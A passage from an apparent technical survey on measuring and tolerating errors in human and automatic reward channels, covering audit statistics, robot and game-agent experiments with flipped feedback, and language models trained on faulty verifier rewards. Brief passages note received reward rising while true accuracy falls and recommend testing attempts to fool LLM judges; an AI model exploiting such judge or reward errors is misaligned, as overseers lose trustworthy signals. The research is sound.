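Developers can usually find a score for each part of a feedback channel, such as a word error rate for the speech recogniser and an accuracy for the sentiment scorer. But none of these scores measures how often, and in which direction, the received reward differs from the intended one, which is what the agent's learning depends on.

### Why component scores are not enough

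Suppose a recogniser turns "well done" into "well then" and "that's good" into "that good". Each transcript has one of its two words wrong, a word error rate of 50%. Both also count as failures in the sentence recognition rate, the share of sentences that a recogniser gets completely right. But "well then" contains no praise, so the robot loses its reward, while "that good" gets almost the same sentiment score as "that's good".

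The transcript with fewer wrong words can even be the more harmful one. *Semantic-WER* (Roy, 2021) gives the example of a two-word insult ending in "you", which one recogniser transcribes as "thank you" and another as "okay". The first transcript has a word error rate of 50% and the second 100%, although the first turns an insult into thanks. Roy's alternative measure gives more weight to names and sentiment words, but the listening test that supported it used only sentences with names.

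Word error rate and changes in meaning are still related. *Semantic Distance* (2021) compares word error rate with a measure of how far a transcript's meaning is from the original, and reports correlations of 0.72 for general speech and 0.65 for requests to a voice assistant. Transcripts with the same word error rate differed more in meaning when that rate was high. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts* (2024) reports that programs judging emotion or sentiment lost nearly 10% in accuracy at word error rates around 40%, and little or nothing at low ones. Some faulty transcripts gave better results than correct ones, possibly because the wrong words happened to favour the right label.

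Newer measures count only errors that change the meaning. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether each transcript preserves the speaker's intent. A recogniser that drops "um", "maybe" and "just" from a request to open the window has a word error rate of 42.9%, but the request is intact. Garbling the name of a program in a six-word request makes the request fail, even though the word error rate is only 16.7%. *SMART* (2026) proposes a similar measure for whole utterances, parts of them and single words. These measures suit commands better than feedback, because dropping "um, maybe" from "um, maybe good" turns doubtful praise into clear praise.

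Precision and recall describe the channel's decisions rather than its transcripts. Recall is the share of good actions that the channel rewards, which is 1 − ρ−. Precision is the share of rewarded actions that are good. It differs from 1 − ρ+ because it also depends on what share of the agent's actions are good. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematics answers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. With a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.9, a checker accepts about 1% of wrong answers if half of all answers are correct, but about 17% of wrong answers if 95% of all answers are correct.

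### Auditing the whole channel

An end-to-end audit compares the reward that reaches the learning algorithm with the reward the person meant to give. The system logs every received reward with its time, the agent's state and action, and a recording of the person. Auditors then sample the reactions and find out the intended reward for each, preferably by playing the recording to the person soon afterwards and asking what they meant. If this would interrupt training too much, careful labellers can judge the recordings instead. Whoever supplies the intended reward should not see the received one first, because it could influence their answer.

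Suppose the auditors collect 100 approving and 100 disapproving reactions:

| Intended reward | Received as positive | Received as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 88 | 12 |
| Disapproval | 20 | 80 |

The channel scored 168 of the 200 reactions correctly, an accuracy of 84%. The false negative rate ρ− is 12/100 = 0.12 and the false positive rate ρ+ is 20/100 = 0.20, so J = 1 − 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.68. These figures cover channel error, not teacher error.

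Another sample of 200 reactions would give slightly different figures. If the errors are independent, the standard error of J is

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.052

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 0.58 to 0.78. Because the feedback an agent needs grows roughly as 1/J², this agent may need 1.6 to 3 times as much as it would with a perfect channel. The auditors would need 800 reactions to halve the width of the interval.

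Sampling 100 positive and 100 negative rewards from the log would not measure ρ+ directly, because the share of positive rewards that followed disapproval also depends on how common approval is. In the table, that share is 20 of 108, or 19%. With the same error rates, it would be about 2.5% if nine in ten reactions were approving.

A log of received rewards also leaves out the reactions that the channel missed, so the auditors need a continuous recording to count them. Suppose the recording contains another 25 approving and 5 disapproving remarks that the system never registered. If the rewards are +1, −1 and 0 for nothing detected, the average reward is (88 − 12)/125 ≈ 0.61 for approval and (20 − 80)/105 ≈ −0.57 for disapproval. The gap is 1.18 out of a possible 2, so the rewards preserve only 0.59 of the difference between approval and disapproval, compared with 0.68 when the auditors ignore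 the missing remarks.

Auditors can sometimes measure the noise without asking anyone to judge the rewards, by sending inputs whose correct reward is certain through the channel. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, the researcher rewrote correct mathematics answers in forms with the same value, so every rejection was a false negative. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. These figures do not measure ρ− during training, because a language model may rarely write answers in the forms that the checkers reject. Playing a recorded "well done" to a robot in several rooms would be a similar test, with a similar limit.

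*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) reports an audit of the one-to-five-star ratings that users of an e-commerce site had given to machine-translated product titles. Three bilingual experts independently rated 1,000 of the translations again, and the correlation between their average ratings and the users' was −0.05. The experts tended to agree with the users' high ratings and disagree with their low ones. The researchers could not rule out that some users had rated the product or the purchase instead of the translation, a problem that checking whether the software recorded each click correctly would not have revealed. The experts also found the titles hard to rate reliably, so user error does not fully explain the lack of correlation.

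### Agreement between people

When several people label the same reactions, researchers usually report how well they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading. Two people who each call a random 90% of remarks praise will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two people, observed and chance agreement are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Auditors can also use kappa to compare received with intended rewards. In the audit of 200 reactions, observed agreement is 0.84 and chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.68, the same as J. The two match because half of the reactions were approving. If 90% had been approving, with the same error rates, J would still be 0.68 but kappa would be 0.49. Kappa is therefore hard to compare between samples with different proportions of praise.

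Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With numerical ratings, researchers usually measure disagreement by the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative when people disagree more than chance would predict. Researchers can also show someone the same item twice to measure how consistently they rate it.

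Two labellers can agree and both be wrong. For example, both may mark a sarcastic "well done" in a transcript as praise. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had two people independently label 200 answers to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. They agreed on all 200, so kappa and alpha were both 1.00. Xin warns that such agreement is unusual for a task with ambiguous cases. Both people also used the same answer key, so a mistake in it could have led them to the same wrong label.

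Low agreement does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because people can have different tastes. Self-consistency is also an imperfect measure of error, since a trainer who has mixed up the two doors may give the same wrong answer every time.

### Ratings against comparisons

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested how to collect more reliable feedback after the disappointing results with star ratings. Many researchers expect people to find it easier to compare two things than to score each one. Sixteen students used a five-point scale to rate 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks, and fourteen students compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Some items appeared twice to measure how consistently each student judged them.

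| Feedback | Alpha between raters | Average alpha of raters with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Standardised ratings, 8 most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Comparisons, 5 most self-consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The researchers standardised the ratings by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings. This removes the difference between strict and generous raters, but comparisons have no equivalent adjustment. Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, although with so few people the difference could be chance (p = 0.16).

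Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on the feedback and used them to improve a translation program. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference translation. The program started at 27.0 and reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. The ratings model's scores also correlated more strongly with the number of edits each translation needed, at −0.22 against −0.13 for the comparisons model. The correlations are negative because better translations need fewer edits.

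Human error probably doesn't explain the advantage of ratings. The researchers also trained reward models on simulated feedback calculated from reference translations. The resulting scores were 28.2 with simulated ratings and 27.8 with simulated comparisons, almost the same as with human feedback. When the program received unlimited simulated rewards directly, it scored 32.5. Having only 800 rated translations therefore seems to have lowered the score much more than the raters' mistakes did.

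Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters increased alpha from 0.28 to 0.51, but BLEU stayed at 28.1. The reason may be that the reward model learned from averages over many raters. If k raters make independent errors, the reliability of their average is roughly

k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

If every student rated every translation, this gives 0.86 for all 16 students and 0.89 for the selected eight. The average over all 16 was already fairly reliable, so selecting raters could improve it only slightly. An alpha of 0.28 would be a much bigger problem for a robot with a single trainer, because it has no such average to learn from.

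### Estimating error rates without a known answer

Repeated judgements provide some information about the noise even when nobody can supply the intended rewards. Suppose the channel flips each reward independently with probability e, and a trainer gives the same judgement twice. The two received rewards differ if the channel flips exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If they differ in 32% of cases, e could be 0.2 or 0.8, because a channel that flips 80% of rewards is as consistent as one that flips 20%. To choose between these values, the researcher has to assume that the channel is right more often than not.

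Wang and colleagues instead collect the rewards received for the same action in the same state, treat the most frequent one as correct, and count how often the received rewards differ from it. With few repetitions, this can badly underestimate the noise, because the most frequent reward is often wrong. If the channel flips 40% of rewards and the agent has three for each action, only 24% will differ from the majority on average. The estimated J is then 0.52, while the true J is 0.2. More repetitions reduce this bias. In video games, where the same image may seldom recur, they treated neighbouring frames as the same state, which is safe only if those frames should receive the same reward.

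Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that a plain majority vote assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and make independent errors. The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from the late 1970s, drops the assumption of equal reliability by giving each annotator a separate confusion matrix. Both the matrices and the correct labels are unknown at first, so a common procedure starts with majority votes, uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates, recalculates the labels using those rates, and repeats until the estimates settle.

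For example, one labeller might be right 95% of the time and two others 60%, with good and bad actions equally common. If the reliable labeller calls an action good and the other two call it bad, a majority vote labels it bad. Under the model, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the action is good and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is bad. The probability that the action is good is therefore 0.152/0.170, or about 89%.

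These multiplications are valid only if the labellers' errors are independent for any given correct label. If the two weaker labellers learned from the same faulty instructions, they may make the same mistakes and so nearly always agree with each other. The procedure may then rate the careful labeller as the unreliable one. Repetition also misses consistent errors. If a recogniser mishears "well done" every time, the estimated error rate is zero. Even a small sample with known intended rewards could reveal both problems.

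### Rewards with more than two values

For graded rewards, auditors can subtract the intended reward from the received one for each reaction. The average of these differences is the bias, and their variance measures how widely they spread around it. A sentiment scorer that adds 0.3 to every intended reward has a bias of 0.3 and a variance of zero.

Bias has to be calculated separately for each level of the intended reward. If a scorer turns −1 into −0.5 and +1 into +0.5, the overall bias is zero when praise and criticism are equally common, even though the scorer has halved the difference between their rewards.

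Rank correlation measures how well the received rewards put actions in the right order. Spearman's version is 1 if the order is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Suppose a robot can choose among five actions, and the received rewards rank them correctly except that the best two are swapped. The rank correlation is 0.9, yet a robot that picks the top-ranked action will always pick the second best. If the worst two are swapped instead, the correlation is still 0.9, but the robot picks the best action.

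In a small simulated task, researchers can calculate each action's true advantage and compare it with the rewards the robot received. The differences reflect teacher error as well as channel error. Advantage is a better standard than value because it compares each action with the alternatives in the same state. If a trainer praises everything the robot does near the dock and nothing elsewhere, the praise will correlate with the value of the actions but have little or no correlation with their advantage, and it won't help the robot choose between them. Because advantages change as the robot learns, researchers have to calculate them for the policy the robot was following when it received the feedback.

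Rewards can also have a high rank correlation and still contain a harmful bias. Adding 0.3 to every reward does not change their order, but it can make the corridor robot pace up and down instead of docking.

### Errors that cluster

The interval of 0.58 to 0.78 for J assumed that the 200 reactions were independent. Suppose they came from ten speakers, each with ten approving and ten disapproving reactions, and the recogniser struggles with some of the voices. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike one speaker's errors are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than the errors of different speakers, and 1 if the channel gets everything right for some speakers and everything wrong for the others. With m reactions per speaker, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect:

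1 + (m − 1) × r

With m = 20 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The 200 reactions then provide about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval for J widens to about 0.46 to 0.90.

An average can also hide a person whose J is negative. If J is 0.78 for nine speakers and −0.22 for the tenth, the average is still 0.68, but a robot trained by the tenth speaker would learn the opposite of what that person wants.

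Xin measured how reward errors cluster in a common method of training language models. The model writes several answers to one problem, an automatic checker scores them, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. In 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small model, the checker's errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, so eight answers were equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was about zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. If a checker rejects eight correct answers because of how the model writes square roots, all eight get the same score and training favours none of them.

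Some of the clustering may come from differences in difficulty, as Xin acknowledges, and as Gupta and Joshi do too. A checker that errs only by rejecting correct answers makes no errors on a problem that the model always gets wrong, so its errors will cluster on easier problems even if it rejects correct answers at random. In that case, however, r cannot exceed ρ−, so difficulty could explain a correlation of 0.53 only if the checker rejected more than half of all correct answers. The measurement is also uncertain. People checked only 5,556 of almost 200,000 answers, so they cannot have identified most of the errors used to calculate the 0.53.

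Gupta and Joshi conclude that the correlation does not necessarily refute some correction methods' assumption that errors are independent. They list the effect of group size on correlated errors as an open question.

### Error rates that change during training

An audit before training can become outdated, because learning changes how often the agent runs into a systematic error.

With language models, the answers can become harder to check. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. The judges missed more mistakes when stronger models had written the solutions, and they rejected more correct solutions when the problems were hard.

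Gupta and Joshi cite figures from this study. The share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model became stronger, so ρ+ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If ρ− were constant at 0.1, for instance, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The false negative rate was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. A model that trains on harder problems as it improves could therefore face more errors of both kinds.

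Zhou and colleagues compared different models and did not follow one model through training, so Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis for checkers with an answer key. They found more direct evidence of drift in other kinds of reward. In one training run that used the model's most common answer as the answer key, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in some 260 steps, while the received reward kept rising. In another study, a weak language model judged medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge did not show this trend.

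### What a noise report should state

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, and that accuracy before training reveals little about robustness during it. They recommend measuring error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted reward next to the one used for training. For a channel that carries human feedback, a useful report would state:

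- the version and settings of each component, the rule for turning reactions into numbers, and what the algorithm receives when the channel detects nothing
- who supplied the intended rewards, whether they had seen the received ones, and how well they agreed with each other and with themselves
- the full table of counts, including missed reactions, with ρ+, ρ− and J, or the bias at each level and the rank correlation for graded rewards
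- an interval that allows for clustering, with separate results for each speaker, room or type of prompt
- the same measurements from the start and end of training, based on what the agent was doing at the time
- the results of deliberate attempts to fool any language model that acts as a judge
- an independent measure of the agent's performance alongside the received reward
- the logged pairs of intended and received rewards, so that other researchers can check the error rates or use them to correct the rewards

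## Robots and game-playing agents under wrong feedback

Once an audit has shown how often a reward is wrong, a developer needs to know whether the agent can still learn from it. Most experiments on this question simulate the errors. A program with access to the correct action gives the feedback in place of a human, and the researchers flip a fixed share of its judgements at random. Some agents learn only from this feedback, while others also receive a correct task reward, which they can fall back on when the feedback is poor.

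### Weighing feedback by its reliability

Advise is the policy-shaping method that multiplies action probabilities based on task rewards by probabilities based on feedback. As Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues describe it in *Policy Shaping* (2013), the trainer always knows the right action, but the channel sometimes garbles the label "right" or "wrong". C is the probability that a label arrives correctly. For each action in each state, the agent subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones. If the result is Δ, the probability that the action is good is

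C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The formula is Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Each "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here, and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount, so two "right" labels make the odds 16 to 1. If C is 0.5, the result is always 50% and the feedback has no effect. When only one action per state can be right, praise for the other actions also counts as evidence against this one.

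Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with simulated flips and a correct task reward. They compared it with reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing. Action biasing adds the feedback to the agent's value estimates only when the agent chooses an action, and control sharing sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone. In the table, 0 means no better than learning without feedback, and 1 appears to mean the maximum possible reward.

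| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, on every action | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Always right, on every action | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 80% right, on half of actions | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| 80% right, on half of actions | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 55% right, on every action | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
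| 55% right, on every action | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |

(The original column headings contradict each other about which results belong to the 55% case. The assignment here follows the paper's text.)

When 55% of labels were right, Advise did about as well as an agent without feedback. With C = 0.55, one label raises the probability that an action is right only from 50% to 55%, so the agent mostly relies on the task reward. The other three methods don't adjust for label accuracy, and in Pac-Man they all did worse than learning without feedback.

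The comparison favours Advise because the researchers gave it the true value of C, while they tuned the other methods on perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. They also varied the size of the reward in action biasing. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 did better than learning without feedback when 80% of labels were right, but far worse when 55% were. No single reward size suited both feedback channels.

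Advise also worked better in a larger game. In a version of Frogger with 33,360 states, where 80% of the labels were right, an agent using Advise still learned faster than one without feedback, while the other methods made almost no difference. Those methods have settings that control how quickly the influence of feedback fades, and a larger game needs a slower fade.

### When the assumed reliability is wrong

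Outside a simulation, the agent doesn't know C. Griffith and colleagues therefore tested Advise with wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8 and half of all actions received a label. The agent learned only slightly faster than without feedback when it assumed a C of 0.55, but in both games it learned faster with an assumed C of 1.0 than with the correct value.

Griffith and colleagues still warn that setting C too high can leave the agent with a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. Suppose the corridor robot goes left towards the dock and the channel changes the trainer's label from "right" to "wrong". The probability that going left is good drops to 20% with C = 0.8, and to 1% with C = 0.99. In the second case, the robot rarely goes left again, so it rarely gets the labels that would correct the mistake. In the two games, labels were frequent enough for the correct ones to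 outnumber the incorrect ones quickly, which probably explains why overconfidence helped. They recommend a value slightly above the true reliability.

No value of C describes a systematic error, because the formula treats each label as independent evidence. If one fault in the channel turns the same criticism into praise ten times in one state, Δ is 10, and with C = 0.8 the formula gives about a one-in-a-million chance that the action is bad.

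### Extending policy shaping to new states

Advise keeps a separate count for every state and action, so it learns nothing about states that have received no feedback. A robot arm with continuously varying joint angles rarely returns to exactly the same state. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) introduced Deep Policy Shaping in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*. It replaces the counts with a neural network that estimates y, the probability that an action is the best one in a given state.

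The training rule allows for wrong labels. According to the network, the chance of a positive label is

y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C)

and training adjusts the network to make the labels it received as likely as possible. If the network is certain that an action is good and a negative label arrives, ordinary training treats this as impossible and imposes an unlimited penalty. With C = 0.8, the label still has a 20% chance, and the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. A few wrong labels therefore can't force the network to abandon a well-supported estimate. The influence of the feedback also shrinks over time, in case the network has fitted the noise.

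Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. The arm received a correct task reward when it was close enough to the target, and a program provided feedback labels, some of them flipped at random. They set C to its true value and averaged the results over 100 random settings of the algorithms' other parameters, because people would rarely have the patience to give feedback for hundreds of tuning runs.

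With perfect labels, Deep Policy Shaping earned 16% more total reward over training than a deep Q-network without feedback. It earned 4% more with 25% of labels flipped and 2% less with 40% flipped, but neither difference was statistically significant. DQN-TAMER, which combines a deep Q-network with predicted human feedback but doesn't model errors, did significantly worse than no feedback at 40% flips, earning 6% less. Deep Policy Shaping probably limits the damage from bad labels, but this experiment doesn't show that it can learn much from them.

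### Tests with people

A simulated teacher can also be wrong in ways that people are not. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people watch recorded Pac-Man games and press one key for good actions and another for bad ones. Agents learned from these labels and from a correct task reward. The researchers compared the results with those from a simulated teacher that judged the same recordings.

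On one board, agents averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. On a second board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and criticised moves from other winning strategies, whereas people could approve of several strategies. In most simulated experiments, only flipped feedback counts as an error, so this kind of criticism is counted as correct.

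The agents assumed that each person's feedback was correct with probability C = 0.7. Cederborg and colleagues did not measure how often it actually was correct, so although the study shows that human feedback was useful, it doesn't show how much error the method can withstand.

Teachers gave no label about 30% of the time. Agents learned faster when they treated silence as approval, but this may depend on the recordings. The recorded moves were better than random, so even labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". Telling teachers that the agent would treat silence as approval made their feedback less useful, with averages of 447 and 371.

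*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used ratings from eight people to train a reward model for a simulated reaching task. Agents did slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones, which the paper attributes to human noise. The small gap could mean either that the method tolerates errors well or that these eight people made few of them.

### Checking feedback against the task reward

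Policy shaping assumes that feedback is equally reliable everywhere. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz argue that errors often depend on the situation, for example when a camera loses sight of an object behind the robot's arm. Their method, REPaIR, uses a correct task reward to estimate which feedback to trust.

At the end of each episode, the agent adds up the task reward. For every action and state, it remembers the highest total of any episode that included them. The trust in positive feedback is

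(highest total for this action − lowest such total) / (highest such total overall − lowest such total)

and the trust in negative feedback is 1 minus this number. Suppose that these totals range from −10 to 90, and the best episode in which the robot went left from the corridor earned 80. Praise for going left then has a trust of (80 + 10)/100 = 0.9, and criticism has a trust of 0.1. The agent keeps feedback above an upper threshold, reverses feedback below a lower one and ignores the rest. With the thresholds that the researchers used for policy shaping, 0.05 and 0.35, it would keep the praise and ignore the criticism.

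A high total reward shows only that an action didn't ruin the episode. A pointless detour on the way to the dock may appear in an episode that earned 80, so false praise for the detour would also look trustworthy. The method also has little evidence to use until the agent has completed the task at least once.

The simulated task was to place four objects in one bin and two in another. The researchers made the feedback wrong in a randomly chosen share of states, so repeating the feedback could not correct it. They added REPaIR to policy shaping, action biasing and control sharing, using one fixed level of confidence in the feedback. They then compared these combinations with each method alone at ten confidence settings.

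When 60% of states had wrong feedback, policy shaping with REPaIR significantly outperformed all ten settings without it, but not ordinary Q-learning, which ignored the feedback. It significantly outperformed Q-learning only when at most 40% of states had wrong feedback. The limit was also 40% for action biasing, and 20% for control sharing.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues emphasise instead that, for every method, REPaIR matched or beat most confidence settings in at least five of the six error levels. This matters when the reliability of the feedback is unknown, although many of the settings it beat were badly matched to the feedback. With perfect feedback, REPaIR did significantly worse than half of the control-sharing settings and 60% of the action-biasing settings, because it sometimes rejected correct feedback.

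REPaIR was also tested on a real robot arm learning to grasp a cup. A camera and an object detector, instead of a person, gave positive feedback for movements that brought the gripper closer to the cup and negative feedback for all others. The gripper hid the cup completely in a quarter of positions and partly in another eighth, so correct movements could receive negative feedback. The task reward was reliable because the gripper could close fully only if it had missed the cup.

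Over 40 attempts, policy shaping with REPaIR scored 1,788 on a measure of total reward, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping alone with C = 0.8 and 1,027 with C = 0.2. Each method had only five runs, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.44). The low score for C = 0.2 is expected, because any value below 0.5 makes the formula treat praise as criticism. The trial shows that the method can run on a robot with real sensor errors, but does not establish whether it helps.

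### Filtering feedback without a task reward

COACH uses human feedback in place of an action's advantage. Its neural-network version, Deep COACH, makes an action more likely after a +1 and less likely after a −1. With 40% of labels flipped at random, J is 0.2, so the agent should need roughly 25 times as much feedback as with perfect labels.

*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) tested Deep COACH with simulated label flips and no task reward. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. With unlimited feedback, the agent slowly learned to balance the pole even when 40% of labels were wrong. With only 1,000 labels, its performance dropped sharply as the flip rate rose, and it sometimes lost skills it had already learned.

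The researchers chose 1,000 labels because that was enough to learn the task with perfect feedback, while 750 was not. By the same rough calculation, 1,000 labels with 40% of them flipped contain about as much information as 40 perfect ones, so failure is expected.

Their own method, CANDERE-COACH, tries to remove the wrong labels before the agent learns from them. It starts with a classifier trained on a small set of correct labels. For each state and action, the classifier estimates the probability that the right label is positive. The method then repeats these steps:

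1. It draws a batch of stored feedback and calculates how surprising each label is. If the classifier gives "good" a probability of 0.9, the label "good" has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1 and "bad" has a loss of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3.
2. It keeps the labels with the lowest losses. If the error rate is 30%, it keeps 70 labels out of every 100.
3. It reverses some of the labels with the highest losses. In the pole-balancing experiments this was 60% of the suspicious ones, so 18 of the remaining 30, and the method discarded the other 12.
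4. It trains both the agent and the classifier on the resulting labels.

The classifier needs retraining because the agent reaches new situations as it improves. In the pole task with 30% flips, a classifier trained once on 25 examples became less accurate over time. With retraining, the share of correct labels in the filtered data rose to about 95%, even without the reversal step. With 40% flips, retraining helped less and this share fluctuated.

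CANDERE-COACH performed significantly better than the alternatives in all three tasks. With 30% of the feedback flipped, it learned to balance the pole and land the spacecraft. With 40% flipped, it still balanced the pole, but unstably, and its average landing score stayed below 200, the threshold for success. The claim that it can learn with up to 40% wrong feedback therefore holds only for some tasks. One comparison agent received the same correct examples without the filter, so the extra data alone does not explain the improvement.

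Each of those correct examples specifies the best action in a state, and the software labels all other actions as bad. The spacecraft has four possible actions, so 150 examples produce 600 correct labels. Providing these examples is demanding because the person must already know how to land the spacecraft. When the researchers also added flips to the examples, the method still worked in the pole task at flip rates of 10% and 20%, but not at 30%.

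The method also has to know the error rate. In his master's thesis, *CANOR COACH*, Li (2024) tested a way of estimating it from contradictions, such as opposite labels for the same action in similar states. In the pole task, the estimate for a true rate of 40% was 38% with 5,000 labels, but 28% with 500. The accurate estimate needed the 5,000 labels, five times as many as the agent had for learning the task. A filter using the 28% estimate would keep 72 of every 100 labels when only 60 are right, so at least 12 wrong ones would get through even if the classifier ranked the labels perfectly.

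Li also reports that a simpler version of the filter succeeded in the pole task with 45% of the feedback flipped, after training on 35 correct examples. All these flips were random and symmetric. If the errors were systematic, retraining could lead the classifier to predict the wrong label. Li leaves errors that depend on the situation or change over time to future work.

### Random noise on rewards from instructions

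Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) tested another kind of error in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Crowd workers wrote instructions, such as "climb down the ladder", for 15 tasks in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A neural network estimated whether the agent's actions so far matched the instruction, and the agent received extra reward when the match improved. The agent also received a correct task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without added noise, agents with the language rewards completed an average of 1,529 episodes, compared with 903 for agents without them.

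The network's score ranged from −1 for no match to 1 for a definite match. The researchers added random numbers to this score, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1.0, and report that language rewards still helped even with considerable noise. The test covered one task according to the text, but an average over all tasks according to the graph's caption.

Agents can probably tolerate this noise more easily than flipped praise. The extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the score. If the software reuses each noisy score at the next step, a score that is too high by 0.5 adds 0.5γ to one reward and subtracts 0.5 from the next. After discounting, the two errors cancel. They can still disturb learning, but they don't accumulate over an episode.

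The network's own mistakes did more harm in one task that involved jumping down a rope. Agents learned significantly more slowly there with language rewards than without them, even though nobody had added noise. For one instruction, to go down the rope to the bottom, the rewards rose more when the agent moved right or left than when it moved down. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the network had trouble learning what "jump" referred to because players often jump while moving sideways.

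### Why the limits are not interchangeable

| Method | Simulated error | Correct task reward | What the method had to know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Random flips | Yes | True C | Helped at 20%, no effect at 45% |
| Deep Policy Shaping | Random flips | Yes | True C | Helped at 0%, no significant effect at 25% or 40% |
| Policy shaping with REPaIR | Feedback wrong in some states | Yes | Suitable trust thresholds | Helped with up to 40% of states wrong |
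| Deep COACH, unlimited labels | Random flips | No | Nothing | Learned pole balancing slowly at 40% |
| Deep COACH, 1,000 labels | Random flips | No | Nothing | Failed at pole balancing at 40% |
| CANDERE-COACH | Random flips | No | Error rate and some correct examples | Succeeded at landing at 30%, not at 40% |

The two Deep COACH results use the same task and flip rate and differ only in the amount of feedback, so a noise limit stated as a percentage means little without the number of labels.

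The standard for success depends on whether the agent also has a task reward. For Advise, feedback helps if the agent learns faster than it would from the task reward alone, which is harder when the task reward is better. The voice-trained robot that tolerated about 20% recognition noise also had a task reward. COACH has none, so its feedback succeeds if the agent learns the task at all. The same feedback might be enough to teach an agent like COACH but only slow down an agent with a good task reward.

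Some methods also received information that a real trainer could not easily provide. Advise and Deep Policy Shaping were given the true C, and CANDERE-COACH was given the true flip rate. Wang and colleagues' correction, which they tested on games, instead estimates the error rates from the rewards.

A 40% error rate in individual labels is also very different from consistently wrong feedback in 40% of states, because repeated visits to a state average out only random errors. REPaIR can sometimes correct feedback that is always wrong in the same states, but it needs the task reward, which an agent trained only by a person doesn't have.

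The same random flip rate can make more of the praise false in a task with more actions. Suppose the teacher praises only the best action and an untrained agent chooses at random. With two actions and a 30% flip rate, 30% of the praise is false. With four actions and the same flip rate, the agent chooses the best one a quarter of the time, so true praise follows 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5% of its actions and false praise follows 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5%. More than half of the praise is then false.

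## Language models trained on wrong rewards

In most recent experiments on how much reward error a language model can tolerate, researchers corrupt the verdicts of an automatic checker rather than human judgements. These experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model solves a mathematics problem or writes a program, and software compares the answer with a reference or runs the program against tests. This method suits noise experiments because the checker's verdicts are nearly perfect, so researchers can corrupt them for training and use the clean ones to measure the model's actual performance.

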